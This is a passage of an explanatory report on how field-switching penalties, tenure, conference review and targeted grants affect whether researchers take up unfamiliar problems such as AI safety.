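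The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers, and it has grown over time in 88% of them. A researcher's first paper in a new broad field, such as a biologist's first paper in economics, typically has a pivot size of about 0.7, up from about 0.5. Hill and colleagues associate that increase with a fall of about two percentage points in the chance of a hit, so someone who would normally have five hits in a hundred papers would have about three. Most papers aren't hits anyway, so this 40% drop matters mainly to people whose next job depends on having one.

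### Reputation or expertise?

The penalty could come from readers, who may not know or trust a newcomer, or from the work itself. In *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (Undark, 2025), the biologist Brandon Ogbunu suspects both causes. He accepts that learning a field should be hard and that part of the penalty reflects this. But he thinks the penalty also supports the cynical view that recognition in science depends on networks and pedigree.

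Hill and colleagues tested how much the audience contributes to the penalty by comparing papers that one person had published in the same journal, where the readers are much the same. The penalty was 26% smaller than in a comparison of all that person's papers, so audience seems to explain about a quarter of it. People with little interest in academic reputations also value high-pivot work less. Papers with the largest pivots are 43% less likely to be cited in a patent than those with the smallest. Patents with the largest pivots have a 29% lower market value than those with the smallest, judged by the owner's share price on the day of issue.

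High-pivot papers more often cite combinations of sources that rarely appear together, so they tend to be new to science and not just to their authors. They also contain fewer of the standard combinations that most highly cited papers rely on. Hill and colleagues infer that newcomers have fresh ideas but too little grounding in the field. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the penalty, which hardly shrinks when they control for both novelty and conventionality.

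### The response to COVID-19

In 2020, scientists in almost every field, including economists, engineers and education researchers, began studying COVID-19. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, which summarises an early version of the pivot study, 67% of researchers who wrote COVID papers had done no relevant research before. The median pivot size of these papers was 0.82. A researcher who had worked on the statistics of urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, scored 0.51 for a paper on a coronavirus vaccine. A third, who already worked on bat viruses and the MERS coronavirus, scored 0.18.

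The researchers who moved to COVID were mostly well established. In 82% of fields, those who published on COVID had longer careers, on average, than their colleagues, and in 83% their earlier papers had done better. Their teams had about 1.5 more members than usual for the field and included unusually many new collaborators. This fits the idea that the difficulty of entering a new topic keeps junior researchers out, although journalists and governments may also have turned mainly to senior scientists for answers.

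Because the COVID papers had had little time to gather citations, Hill and colleagues scored each paper by the share of its journal's 2000 to 2019 papers that became hits. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that they compared 83,000 COVID papers with 2.63 million others. The COVID papers scored higher on average, but among them, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work scored lowest. This held after Hill and colleagues controlled for team size, new collaborators, career stage, earlier impact and funding.

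Among COVID papers, though, the penalty appeared in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough of them, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers from the same year. If there were no penalty, chance alone would produce an apparent one in about half the fields. Some fields had as few as 20 COVID papers, so the estimates are noisy, but the penalty may well have been weaker when so many readers wanted the results.

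Researchers who moved to COVID mostly didn't wait for grants. COVID papers were less likely than other papers to acknowledge one, however far the researchers had moved from their earlier work, and in science as a whole grants mainly support small changes of topic. The low rate for COVID papers must be partly because agencies take months to award money. Still, many scientists evidently moved without a grant to do so, because the problem was important and the potential credit was large.

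It would be risky to expect the same of an ordinary safety problem, because the pandemic also made it harder to carry on with existing work. In an April 2020 survey that Kellogg Insight describes, scientists' average working week had fallen from 61.4 to 54.4 hours, with the steepest drops in fields that depend on laboratories. By January 2021, scientists outside COVID research reported 38% fewer new ideas than before the pandemic. The new topic therefore became more attractive while the old one became less so. The pandemic also affected all of science at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with.

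### Objections to the pivot penalty

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published a reviewer's assessment of the working paper in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025). The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the study, but thought it underexplored the benefits of pivoting and was concerned that it measured distance by journals instead of fields. The reviewer also raised the concern that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the results.

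The choice to measure distance by cited journals matters most in computer science, where much of the research on AI safety appears. Publication databases list each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so an author who used to cite papers from NeurIPS 2018 and now cites papers from NeurIPS 2020 seems to have moved, even if the subject is the same. Ten fields show no penalty, and the three largest of them are branches of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware, but larger branches of computer science do show one. Hill and colleagues also recalculated the distances using the fields of the cited papers, and the penalty remained. But they had only 154 fields, too few to register most moves within machine learning. Neither measure gives a reliable figure for a computer vision researcher who takes up interpretability.

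The penalty looks similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, which suggests that it isn't just a delay in papers being noticed. But this doesn't show how long the penalty lasts for a researcher who stays with the new topic. The main measure looks back only three years, so after three years on a new topic, a scientist's papers about it no longer count as pivots. Dashun Wang, a co-author, told Physics World that changing direction is a disadvantage "at least initially". Someone who plans to stay will probably face the penalty mainly at the start.

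Selection is harder to account for. Comparing papers by the same person removes lasting differences in ability, but a scientist may change topic because the old one is no longer productive, or may contribute a small statistical analysis to a friend's paper in another field. An Zeng, who studies topic switching at Beijing Normal University, told Physics Today (*The impact of switching research fields*) that the mechanism needs further investigation. Scientists might have an exciting idea in another field and then move, or decide to move and then look for an idea.

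Hill and colleagues' best reply uses 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction gives scientists who were building on the paper a reason to change topic that doesn't depend on their own talent or ideas. Using difference-in-differences, Hill and colleagues compared scientists who had cited a retracted paper more than once, but hadn't written it, with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the second group, the first group's pivot size rose by 0.037 after the retraction, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

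The direction of this result supports a causal penalty for changing topic, but the fall is suspiciously large. Based on the usual relationship between pivot size and hits, such a small move should lower the hit rate by about 0.3 points. Retractions probably also do harm in other ways, such as by wasting months of work or making a whole topic look unreliable. Scientists who leave a topic because of a retraction may also do worse than those who leave because another problem interests them.

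Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's value to society. Kamal and Baten (2025) examined 28 million articles and found that teams with more first-time authors produce more disruptive work, meaning roughly that later papers cite it in place of the older work it built on. Overall, more disruptive papers tended to receive fewer citations. Beginners aren't the same as experienced scientists changing topic, but the result suggests that citation counts can undervalue what newcomers contribute. Staying on the same topic also has drawbacks. University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama’s group* describes a survey of 270 mid-career life scientists, in which those who had spent a moderate amount of time on their first topic later produced the most novel work.

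Hill and colleagues' results partly answer the objection that citations understate the value of pivots. Pivots are even scarcer in the top 0.1% of papers by citations than in the top 5%, which suggests that they don't pay off through rare breakthroughs. The patent results also show that the penalty extends beyond academic citations. However, a safety researcher hopes to prevent accidents, and neither citations nor patents measure that. This is a good reason for a funder to support pivots anyway, but it helps the scientist less, because the next hiring committee will look at citations.

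### How often scientists change topic

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They linked two of a physicist's papers whenever both cited the same source, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. The typical physicist worked on about four topics in a career. Half of the physicists had over 70% of their papers in their three largest topics.

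The number of topics each physicist worked on hardly changed over the twentieth century, but earlier physicists tended to stay with one topic for a long time before starting another, whereas later ones alternated between several. A researcher can therefore take up a new problem without giving up the old one, and must lose much less by doing so than by moving completely. Changes of topic also tend to be gradual. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* reports an earlier analysis in which most scientists' interests stayed remarkably similar throughout their careers.

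Zeng and colleagues found that the most productive physicists switched topics less than average during the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. An older professor may manage several topics because students do much of the work, so productivity could be the cause of the switching. The sample also leaves out most people whose careers ended after an unsuccessful switch, since few of them would have reached 50 papers.

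Scientists are more likely to start on a topic when more of their previous collaborators work on it, and productive, highly cited collaborators have the most influence. The effect is weaker for people who usually write in large teams. Some of the effect is surely selection, because people who are already curious about a topic seek out colleagues who know it. A knowledgeable co-author should also make the move easier, though in Hill and colleagues' data the penalty persists whether or not a team has new members.

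### Changing subject before the doctorate

Changing subject lowered doctoral applicants' chances of admission at one large American university, even though they had no research group or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to the university, 38.5% of which were for a subject other than that of the applicant's last degree. Among applicants to the same programme in the same year, after adjusting for grades, test scores and background, changing subject reduced the chance of admission by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A grade average 0.06 points lower on the four-point American scale would have the same effect.

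Students who had changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time they were 10.7% less likely to graduate than comparable students who hadn't. They published about as much and were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues caution that they can't show changing subject caused the slower graduation. Students who like novelty may be more inclined both to change subject and to leave. A letter from a recommender in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although this wasn't statistically significant on the main measure.

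These are moves between disciplines, such as from psychology to neuroscience. A computer science student who picks a safety topic over another topic in machine learning usually stays in the same discipline and presumably faces a smaller penalty. But Hill and colleagues find a penalty even among authors in their first three years of publishing, so being new to research doesn't remove it.

### Do AI research tools make switching easier?

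The papers in the pivot study all predate 2021, and language models could then do little to help a newcomer read a literature or write code. Current tools may well make it easier to enter a new field, especially if newcomers struggle because they don't know the standard sources. There is little direct evidence on this, and the best available study concerns breadth.

Musser reports that James Evans and colleagues examined 41 million papers, using a language model to flag those produced at least partly with AI. Evans also worked on the biomedical chemistry study. Scientists with flagged papers published over three times as many articles as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers. But the AI tools favoured established fields over the exploration of new ideas. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may not explain the threefold difference.

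An AI tool that halves the time needed to learn a new topic makes switching easier, but if it also triples how much a researcher can publish on their current topic, staying becomes more attractive too. Whether AI leads more researchers to take up unfamiliar safety problems depends on which effect is larger.

### Which safety problems are cheap to take up?

Safety problems are easiest to take up when researchers can study them with methods they already use and publish in places where they are already known. Moving from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots is one example. Someone who wants to study whether a model is deceiving its supervisors may have to invent the experiment first, and has fewer standard sources to build on. The conference counts include far more papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming than on control, which fits this pattern. The difficulty of switching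 is only one possible explanation, because chatbots also created commercial demand for jailbreak research, and control is a newer subject.

Researchers can take up a new problem more easily if it comes in pieces small enough for a side project or a single student, and if people who know the problem are willing to be co-authors. They lose a lot if the problem requires a full move to another discipline. Xiang and colleagues note that scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic even when substantial grants are available for particular topics.

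Anyone who wants more academics to work on a problem far from their field could restate part of it in terms their field already uses. However, researchers may then work only on the familiar part. For example, the question of whether an AI system would resist correction might become a test of whether it follows instructions. Many more researchers know how to study that, but the results may not answer the original question.

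## Do tenure and evaluation rules deter unfamiliar problems?

A professor with tenure can publish a few poorly cited papers without losing their job, so the pivot penalty should matter much less to them than to someone whose contract is about to end. But to get tenure, researchers have to produce work that a committee recognises as successful. Tenure might therefore keep people away from unfamiliar problems early in their careers and let them take these up later. American professors do become slightly more adventurous after tenure, but they rarely leave their old topics, and the data don't show that tenure is the cause.

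### What tenure is supposed to do

Under the selection theory, the years before tenure are a long, hard test that identifies people who will keep doing good research whatever their incentives. The theory predicts that their output will not fall after tenure, and it gives no particular reason to expect them to change topic.

The incentive theory emphasizes that the threat of dismissal makes junior academics work hard and choose projects they can finish before the tenure decision. Once they have tenure, they may do less or settle for routine extensions of earlier work. If this is right, academics tend to avoid unfamiliar problems before tenure and are not much more likely to take them up afterwards.

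Universities usually defend tenure with the exploration theory, the idea that job security lets people attempt things that will probably fail. *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) summarises an argument for it by the economist Gustavo Manso, who points out that a failed attempt at something innovative looks a lot like shirking, so an employer who punishes poor results will also deter ambitious projects. If the theory is right, researchers should take up more new topics after tenure and have more failures.

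All three theories could be partly true, and the mix could differ between disciplines.

### Output and citations around tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) is the largest study of the question. It follows 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. All of them moved from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015, and the researchers treat that promotion as the moment of tenure.

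Researchers' average number of papers per year rises steeply until the year before tenure and then levels off. The turning point comes at tenure whether people get it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so it isn't simply an effect of age. Output falls after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. It stays high in the other ten disciplines, which mostly rely on laboratories, grants and teams of students. Very few people stop publishing, which counts against the idea that academics publish only to get tenure.

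Professors publish fewer highly cited papers after tenure, and those papers make up a smaller share of their output. Their most cited paper in the eleven-year period studied also comes before tenure more often than chance would predict.

Tripodi and colleagues compared these careers with those of similar researchers outside the tenure system. One group had earned doctorates in the same field and year but hadn't got tenure by the end of the period. Others had moved to Britain, Germany or France, or had joined American government agencies. The comparison also included staff at two large universities whose jobs couldn't lead to tenure. None of these groups shows the same sharp turn in output. The tenure decision therefore probably affects how much people publish, although those who enter the tenure track may differ from those who don't.

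### Novel work is not the same as neglected work

The study measures two kinds of novelty, and neither shows directly whether someone has taken up a neglected problem.

Tripodi and colleagues grouped each professor's papers by shared references to find topics that were new to that professor, as Zeng and colleagues did for physicists. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of professors worked on at least one new topic and about a third abandoned an old one. Almost all continued with at least one earlier topic. So tenured professors mostly add topics to their existing work.

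The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence about tenure than it seems, because some topics will appear only in the second half of any eleven-year stretch of a scientist's career. To attribute the new topics to tenure, we would need to know how many new topics similar scientists without tenure start over the same period. The comparisons with other careers mainly concern the number of papers, so they don't settle this.

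To measure what was new to science, the researchers looked at pairs of journals that a paper cites together. Each pair gets a score

$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

where n is the number of times the literature cites journals i and j together, μ is the average number in randomly shuffled versions of the citation network, and σ is the standard deviation across those versions. If two journals appear together 40 times, and the shuffled networks give an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the score is −2 and the pairing is unusual. A paper counts as novel if at least about a tenth of its pairs have scores below zero.

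By this measure, professors' papers became slightly more novel after tenure. The chance that a paper was novel rose by 1.6 percentage points among papers by the same person in the same subfield, and by 0.7 points among papers by the same person in the same journal. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) says that professors were "much more likely" to do work that was new to science, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Novelty also rose gradually over the whole period, without a clear break at tenure. Tripodi and colleagues describe the link with tenure as a correlation.

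Unusual citations are also a poor guide to neglected problems. A historian who uses a language model to read medieval tax records may cite an unusual mix of journals without working on a safety problem. A study of how to stop an AI agent from copying itself could cite only the usual machine learning conferences and count as conventional, even if hardly anyone else works on the question. A topic that is new to a professor can also be the most fashionable one in the field.

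Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more likely to be highly cited than papers that continued their old topics. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because a topic counts here only if the professor wrote several linked papers on it, so unsuccessful one-off attempts are often left out. The comparison is therefore between new topics that led to several papers and old topics that may have had few ideas left. It suggests that changing topics can lead to more highly cited work for professors who persist, but it doesn't show how likely a professor starting a new topic is to succeed.

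### Economists after tenure

Brogaard and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about economics and finance. They followed 980 professors who had worked in the top 50 American departments, from five years before tenure to ten years after, and counted their papers in 51 leading journals. Economists have strong reasons to aim for a few of these journals because a paper in one of the top five is nearly required for tenure, according to INET's *The Tyranny of the Top Five Journals*.

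Professors' output fell by about 30% in the two years after tenure and by another 15% over the following eight. The number of papers in the top tenth by citations also fell by about 30% at first, then by another 35%, while papers in the bottom tenth became more common. The first drop would partly be expected if people get tenure just after an unusually good run. The later decline is harder to explain that way, and Brogaard and colleagues attribute it to professors taking fewer risks.

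That reading is open to doubt, because a professor who attempts harder problems and usually fails would also publish fewer successful papers. Citations don't show whether a professor took risks that failed or put in less effort. However, one might expect risk-taking to produce some more hits as well as more flops, and this sample showed no increase in hits, even among professors who had started at the ten most prestigious universities.

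Brogaard and colleagues tested whether economists branched out after getting tenure. They checked whether each paper had a new co-author, appeared in a journal where its author hadn't published before, or fell in a new subject area, such as labour economics or finance. When they compared papers by the same person and allowed for the years since that person started out, they found that tenure made no detectable difference to any of the three.

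This result need not conflict with the many new topics that Tripodi and colleagues found, because the two studies use very different units. A labour economist who turns from minimum wages to the effects of automation has changed topic without changing subject area. The data also cover only economics and finance journals, so an economist who started writing about climate models or AI safety for journals in those fields would seem to publish less.

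### Scientists with time to fail

Research funding provides better evidence on exploration, since some scientists get long-term security and others of similar standing don't. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, supports biomedical researchers for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, pay for a defined project over a shorter period and are hard to renew without results.

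*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 federally funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled the investigators', then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' work changed after the investigators were appointed.

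The appointment was associated with a 39% increase in papers and a 96% increase in papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Changes in their papers' subject keywords suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

The results may reflect selection. Howard Hughes looks for scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges can use information that isn't in a publication record, such as an interview or an unpublished result. Weighting the comparison group can't correct for that. The 35% rise in flops is some evidence against selection, since merely picking better scientists should have led to fewer flops. But the investigators also published 39% more papers overall, so the share that flopped stayed about the same. The rise is therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking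 than it first appears.

The appointment also brings prestige and generous funding, so it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the funder's patience. Still, the comparison is more convincing than either tenure study because it contrasts two sets of rules for scientists at a similar level. It suggests that frequent reviews may discourage exploration. It doesn't show that secure scientists will explore the problems that a government or charity considers urgent, since the scheme is meant to let them follow their own ideas.

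### Evaluation in machine learning

Machine learning is close to the opposite of the Howard Hughes scheme, because its three main conferences a year give researchers a major deadline every few months. Submissions have also grown faster than places. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions and an acceptance rate of 27%, compared with 11,603 and 32% the year before.

If committees count papers, even a small bias against unfamiliar work can greatly reduce a student's chance of publishing enough of them. Suppose each submission has an independent 27% chance of acceptance and a student submits every paper to up to three conferences. Each paper then has a 61% chance of being accepted somewhere (1 − 0.73³), and the chance that three papers all get in is 23%. If reviewers' unfamiliarity with a topic lowers the chance per submission to 20%, those figures fall to 49% and 12%. A student who needs three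 papers to be competitive for a job then has about half the chance of getting them. The 20% is invented, and real decisions on the same paper aren't independent, but a lower acceptance rate generally hurts more when a student needs several papers accepted.

Fast publication cycles also have an advantage, because a student can try a safety question for a few months, write one paper and go back to their main topic if it doesn't work. Fast cycles help much less with a question that needs two years of work before there is anything to publish.

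Conference organisers are now trying to limit the number of papers. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 submissions per author, but only one for authors it classes as new because they lack an earlier publication record. The general limit is high enough to affect only the most prolific authors. The limit for new authors probably affects mostly students, but it may also catch experienced scientists from other disciplines, who could still submit their best safety paper but could not spread the risk over several.

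Reviewers may also be less able to judge unfamiliar work than they used to be. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 73,089 reviews from computer science conferences, reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Nearly all the reviews from the early years come from ICLR, and most other venues appear only from 2023, so some of the fall may reflect the change in venues.

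Reviewers' low confidence could hurt or help papers on new topics, because an unsure reviewer might reject what they don't understand or give it the benefit of the doubt. If low confidence simply makes decisions more random, unfamiliar papers are at no greater disadvantage than others, but submitting many papers becomes a better strategy than perfecting one.

Several conferences, including ICLR and ICML, have responded to the shortage of reviewers by making authors review more if they submit more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about 20 papers per round while the rest submit about two. Each scientist's chance of being assigned a review is proportional to

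$$w = 1 + \rho k$$

where k is the number of papers they submit and ρ is the strength of the rule. With ρ at zero, the five prolific scientists do 5% of the reviewing. With ρ at 3, each has a weight of about 61 against 7 for everyone else, and together they do about 31%. In the simulation, reviewers prefer papers close to their own work, so accepted papers come to cluster around the tastes of the prolific few.

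The researchers chose the settings by hand and present this as a demonstration that the effect is possible, not as a forecast. The effect could also help safety research. If prolific authors now work on jailbreaks or interpretability, they will judge work on those subjects favourably, and problems that still have few authors will be at a disadvantage.

### Tenure doesn't cover the students

A tenured philosopher who takes up an unfamiliar problem risks mainly their own time, but a tenured professor of machine learning usually works through doctoral students, who need papers to get their next job. Tripodi and colleagues find that papers in laboratory-based disciplines more often have an author in their first two years of publishing. In such fields, tenure protects the professor but leaves much of the risk with the people who do the experiments.

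This may help explain why professors add topics without dropping old ones. A professor can keep most of the group on established work and let one student who already has a safe paper accepted try something new. It also means that giving professors more security might do little to encourage work on unfamiliar safety problems unless their students get some too, for example through longer funding or a second project that is likely to work.

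### Who moves into AI safety, and how do reviewers treat them?

Lu and colleagues studied who moves into AI as a whole. They labelled 3.7 million computer scientists by their main field in each year (AI, systems or theory) and found 918,862 changes of label, 54% of them into AI. They describe the people who moved into AI as mid-career and moderately established. The probability of moving was highest for people at about the 82nd percentile for earlier publication rate. Similarly, established scientists moved more readily in response to COVID-19.

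The same people might not move into AI safety, since AI was already popular and well funded and the field labels are crude. Someone who writes two papers on operating systems one year and one on neural networks the next counts as having moved.

The conference classification in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* doesn't record whether the authors of safety papers were students, assistant professors or tenured. It also covers only accepted papers, which leaves out the figure needed to judge reviewers:

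$$\frac{\text{safety's share of accepted papers}}{\text{safety's share of submissions}} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate for safety papers}}{\text{overall acceptance rate}}$$

Safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026. Assuming an overall acceptance rate of 27%, as at ICLR, reviewers accepted only 22% of safety papers if safety made up 10% of submissions. If it made up 7%, they accepted 32%, and safety was an advantage. The rapid growth since 2023 shows that reviewers aren't rejecting safety papers wholesale. That growth is less reassuring about control, which had nine accepted papers in eight years, because the count doesn't show whether reviewers rejected control papers or researchers never submitted them.

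ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so a researcher could classify all the submissions by subject and compare acceptance rates. A lower rate for safety papers wouldn't prove bias, since those papers might be worse. The comparison would also leave out papers that students decided not to write because they expected rejection.

None of these studies counts the faculty posts advertised in AI safety or examines how hiring committees weigh safety papers against others. Both could matter as much as tenure, because a student is unlikely to specialise in a subject if no department seems willing to hire in it. Faculty rosters like those that Tripodi and colleagues used could show whether professors take up safety before or after tenure, but theirs end in 2020, when the three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers. Professors who got tenure in 2024, as the subject began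 to grow quickly, won't have five years of work after tenure until 2029.

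## How far can grants redirect research?

Funders have little say over tenure or hiring, but they can offer money for work on a topic they choose. The best evidence on how scientists respond to these targeted grants comes from American biomedicine. Most applicants already work close to the topic, and getting other scientists to change topics even slightly appears to take a great deal of money. There is also some evidence that grant winners return to their old topics within a few years.

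### How targeted calls work

For most grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), scientists choose their own topic, which can be almost anything within the agency's broad mission. NIH also runs targeted calls, known as requests for applications, which are one-off competitions with a stated topic and their own money and review panel. One was for new technologies to study the microbes that live in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

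NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also have some influence, because they ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by advocacy groups. How topics are chosen affects how to read the results. If scientists neglect an area because they find it dull or unpromising, the grant money has to make up for that as well as for the effort of moving, so the results will overstate how much money the move alone requires. If lobbyists tend to pick diseases where research is ready to advance, the results will understate that amount.

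### Similarity counts for more than money

Myers paired each funding call with each of the roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application.

To measure how close a scientist already was to a call, Myers compared the call's text with the scientist's earlier publications, using the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, the main search engine for medical papers. The similarity of two documents a and b is

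$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x}=\lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}$$

where f is how common topic j is in the whole literature, and λ increases with the number of times the topic occurs in document x. If λ is 1 in both documents, a shared topic adds 1/f to the score. A topic that occurs in one document out of 100 then adds 100 points, and one that occurs in one out of 10,000 adds 10,000. Two documents about dengue therefore score as much more alike than two documents that both merely concern vaccines.

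Myers then modelled the decision to apply as

$$\Pr(\text{apply}) = F(s) + G(p) + \delta n + \text{controls}$$

where s is similarity, p is the total money available and n is the number of competitors the scientist expects. Nobody records what scientists expect, and the actual number of applicants is a poor substitute because an attractive topic draws in a scientist and their rivals alike. So Myers first predicted everyone's chance of applying, and then added up the predictions for all the other scientists. This works if one scientist's closeness to a call affects the others only by making that scientist a likelier competitor.

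Similarity mattered much more than money. In one version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying by 0.175 percentage points, more than three times the average chance of 0.055%. An increase of one standard deviation in money raised it by 0.041 points, and the same increase in competition lowered it by 0.048 points. In other versions, similarity had between three and six times the effect of money. Leaving out competition makes the effect of money look even smaller, since a bigger budget also attracts more rivals.

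Similarity matters mostly for the scientists closest to the call. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the article's publisher, the American Economic Association, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. So a scientist closer to the topic than four fifths of their colleagues is still very unlikely to apply.

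### The price of a small change

The model also gives an estimate of how much extra money would make up for a given loss of similarity. The published abstract says only that a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of funding, but the article's online appendix estimates that making up for a one-standard-deviation loss of similarity takes a fourfold increase in the NIH funding a scientist can expect.

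One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be unusually close to this work. A DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away, at about the average distance for an NIH application. By this estimate, the virologist would need four times the expected funding to find the second project as attractive as the first.

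The often-quoted price of an extra $1 million a year comes from the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract omits this figure, so it is safer to treat it as provisional. The same applies to the working paper's figure, cited in Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), that scientists wanted about $80,000 more for each additional competitor.

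In practice, NIH pays far less than four times as much. Winners of targeted calls received about 9% more in their first year than winners of open competitions in the same research area and period. Among scientists who won both kinds of grant, the targeted one was about 22% larger in its first year and 12% larger over its whole life. The premium is presumably this small because most applicants already worked near the topic and had to change their research little.

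The fourfold estimate describes a typical scientist, but a funder who wants ten new groups doesn't have to persuade typical scientists. Some of the 140,000 people will be bored with their current topic, or have a recent result that happens to point towards the new one, and they may switch for much less money. The estimate matters more to a funder who wants to move a large part of a field.

### What might ten laboratories cost?

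Suppose a funder wants ten laboratories to shift their research by one standard deviation. An ordinary grant pays each laboratory $400,000 a year for five years, or $2 million in total, close to the $1.9 million average in Myers's data. Suppose also that the laboratories respond exactly as the fourfold estimate implies and care only about expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. The chances of winning used below are invented.

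| Chance of winning an ordinary grant | What the funder offers | Expected funding per year, before and after | Cost of ten grants over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The same chance, with grants of $1.6 million a year | $100,000, then $400,000 | $80 million |
| 25% | A guaranteed grant of $400,000 a year | $100,000, then $400,000 | $20 million |
| 50% | A guaranteed grant of $800,000 a year | $200,000, then $800,000 | $40 million |

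Ten ordinary grants would cost $20 million. The first funder therefore pays $60 million extra, while the second gets the same response at no extra cost by removing the risk of rejection. However, a funder who guarantees grants has to know in advance which ten laboratories to invite, and gives up the comparison of proposals that a competition provides. Real scientists may also not treat a bigger grant and a safer one as interchangeable. Still, the example suggests that a funder with limited money should consider inviting a few laboratories before it raises the size of its awards.

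The costs in the table also don't scale simply. If moving a second standard deviation required another fourfold increase, expected funding would have to rise sixteenfold in total, and a laboratory that switched from vaccine trials to the security of DNA synthesis would be moving much further than two standard deviations. Few scientists apply for grants that far from their own work, so any estimate of what such a move would cost is mostly extrapolation.

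### Who applies, and what they produce

Targeted research might still be good value. Myers found that the scientists who pursue these grants may be productive enough to more than offset the additional cost. Before the funding decision, applicants to targeted and open competitions had published about the same number of papers as first or last author (averages of 17.3 and 17.5). Afterwards, applicants to targeted competitions published an average of 10.3 and the others 9.0. These raw averages include applicants who were turned down, so they reflect the applicants and their fields as well as the grants.

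Controlling for the applicant, the project and the competition, Myers found that winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals in which a scientist then published by about 7%. Dinerstein quotes the working paper's conclusion that targeted calls produce more but not better science.

A funder who cares about one topic can reasonably count these scientists' productivity as a benefit. The benefit to science as a whole is smaller, since productive people would presumably have done good work on something else. Evidence from France is less favourable to targeted funding. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, describe a study by Carayol and Lanoë of an agency that ran both targeted and open calls from 2005. Papers from the open calls had more citations, although winners of the targeted calls gained more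 new co-authors. New co-authors could matter a good deal for a neglected problem, because scientists tend to follow their collaborators into topics.

### Do winners change more than losers?

Mancuso and Broström tested whether targeted funding changes what researchers study. They examined 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. For each call, they studied the winners, the rejected applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied. They measured how closely each person's publications resembled the text of the call and compared the groups using difference-in-differences.

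Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did. But the study didn't detect that winners moved any faster than unsuccessful applicants. This lack of difference was most striking among men and junior researchers. Differences in how much the groups published don't explain the result.

Mancuso and Broström had expected money to make a difference, but had also suggested why it might not. Applying takes weeks of reading and talking to possible partners, and a scientist who has done that work may pursue the idea with other money even if the application fails. A study of 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary work found that they later published more than similar non-applicants, whether or not they won a grant, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a call for proposals influences many more researchers than it funds.

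The other explanation is that applicants were already moving towards the topic, and the call only gave them somewhere to send a proposal. Matching them with similar non-applicants can't rule this out, because a scientist's plans don't appear in past publications. If the first explanation is right, a funder could redirect research cheaply by running well-publicised competitions with few winners. But if applicants were already moving towards the topic, such a competition would have no effect and would waste a lot of people's time.

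### After the money ends

In the American data, winners of targeted grants at first published papers close to the topic of the call, but their papers became less similar to it a few years after the award. According to Dinerstein's account of the working paper, many of them returned to their primary interests. Dinerstein also quotes Myers's view that lasting change would probably need much larger and sustained investment.

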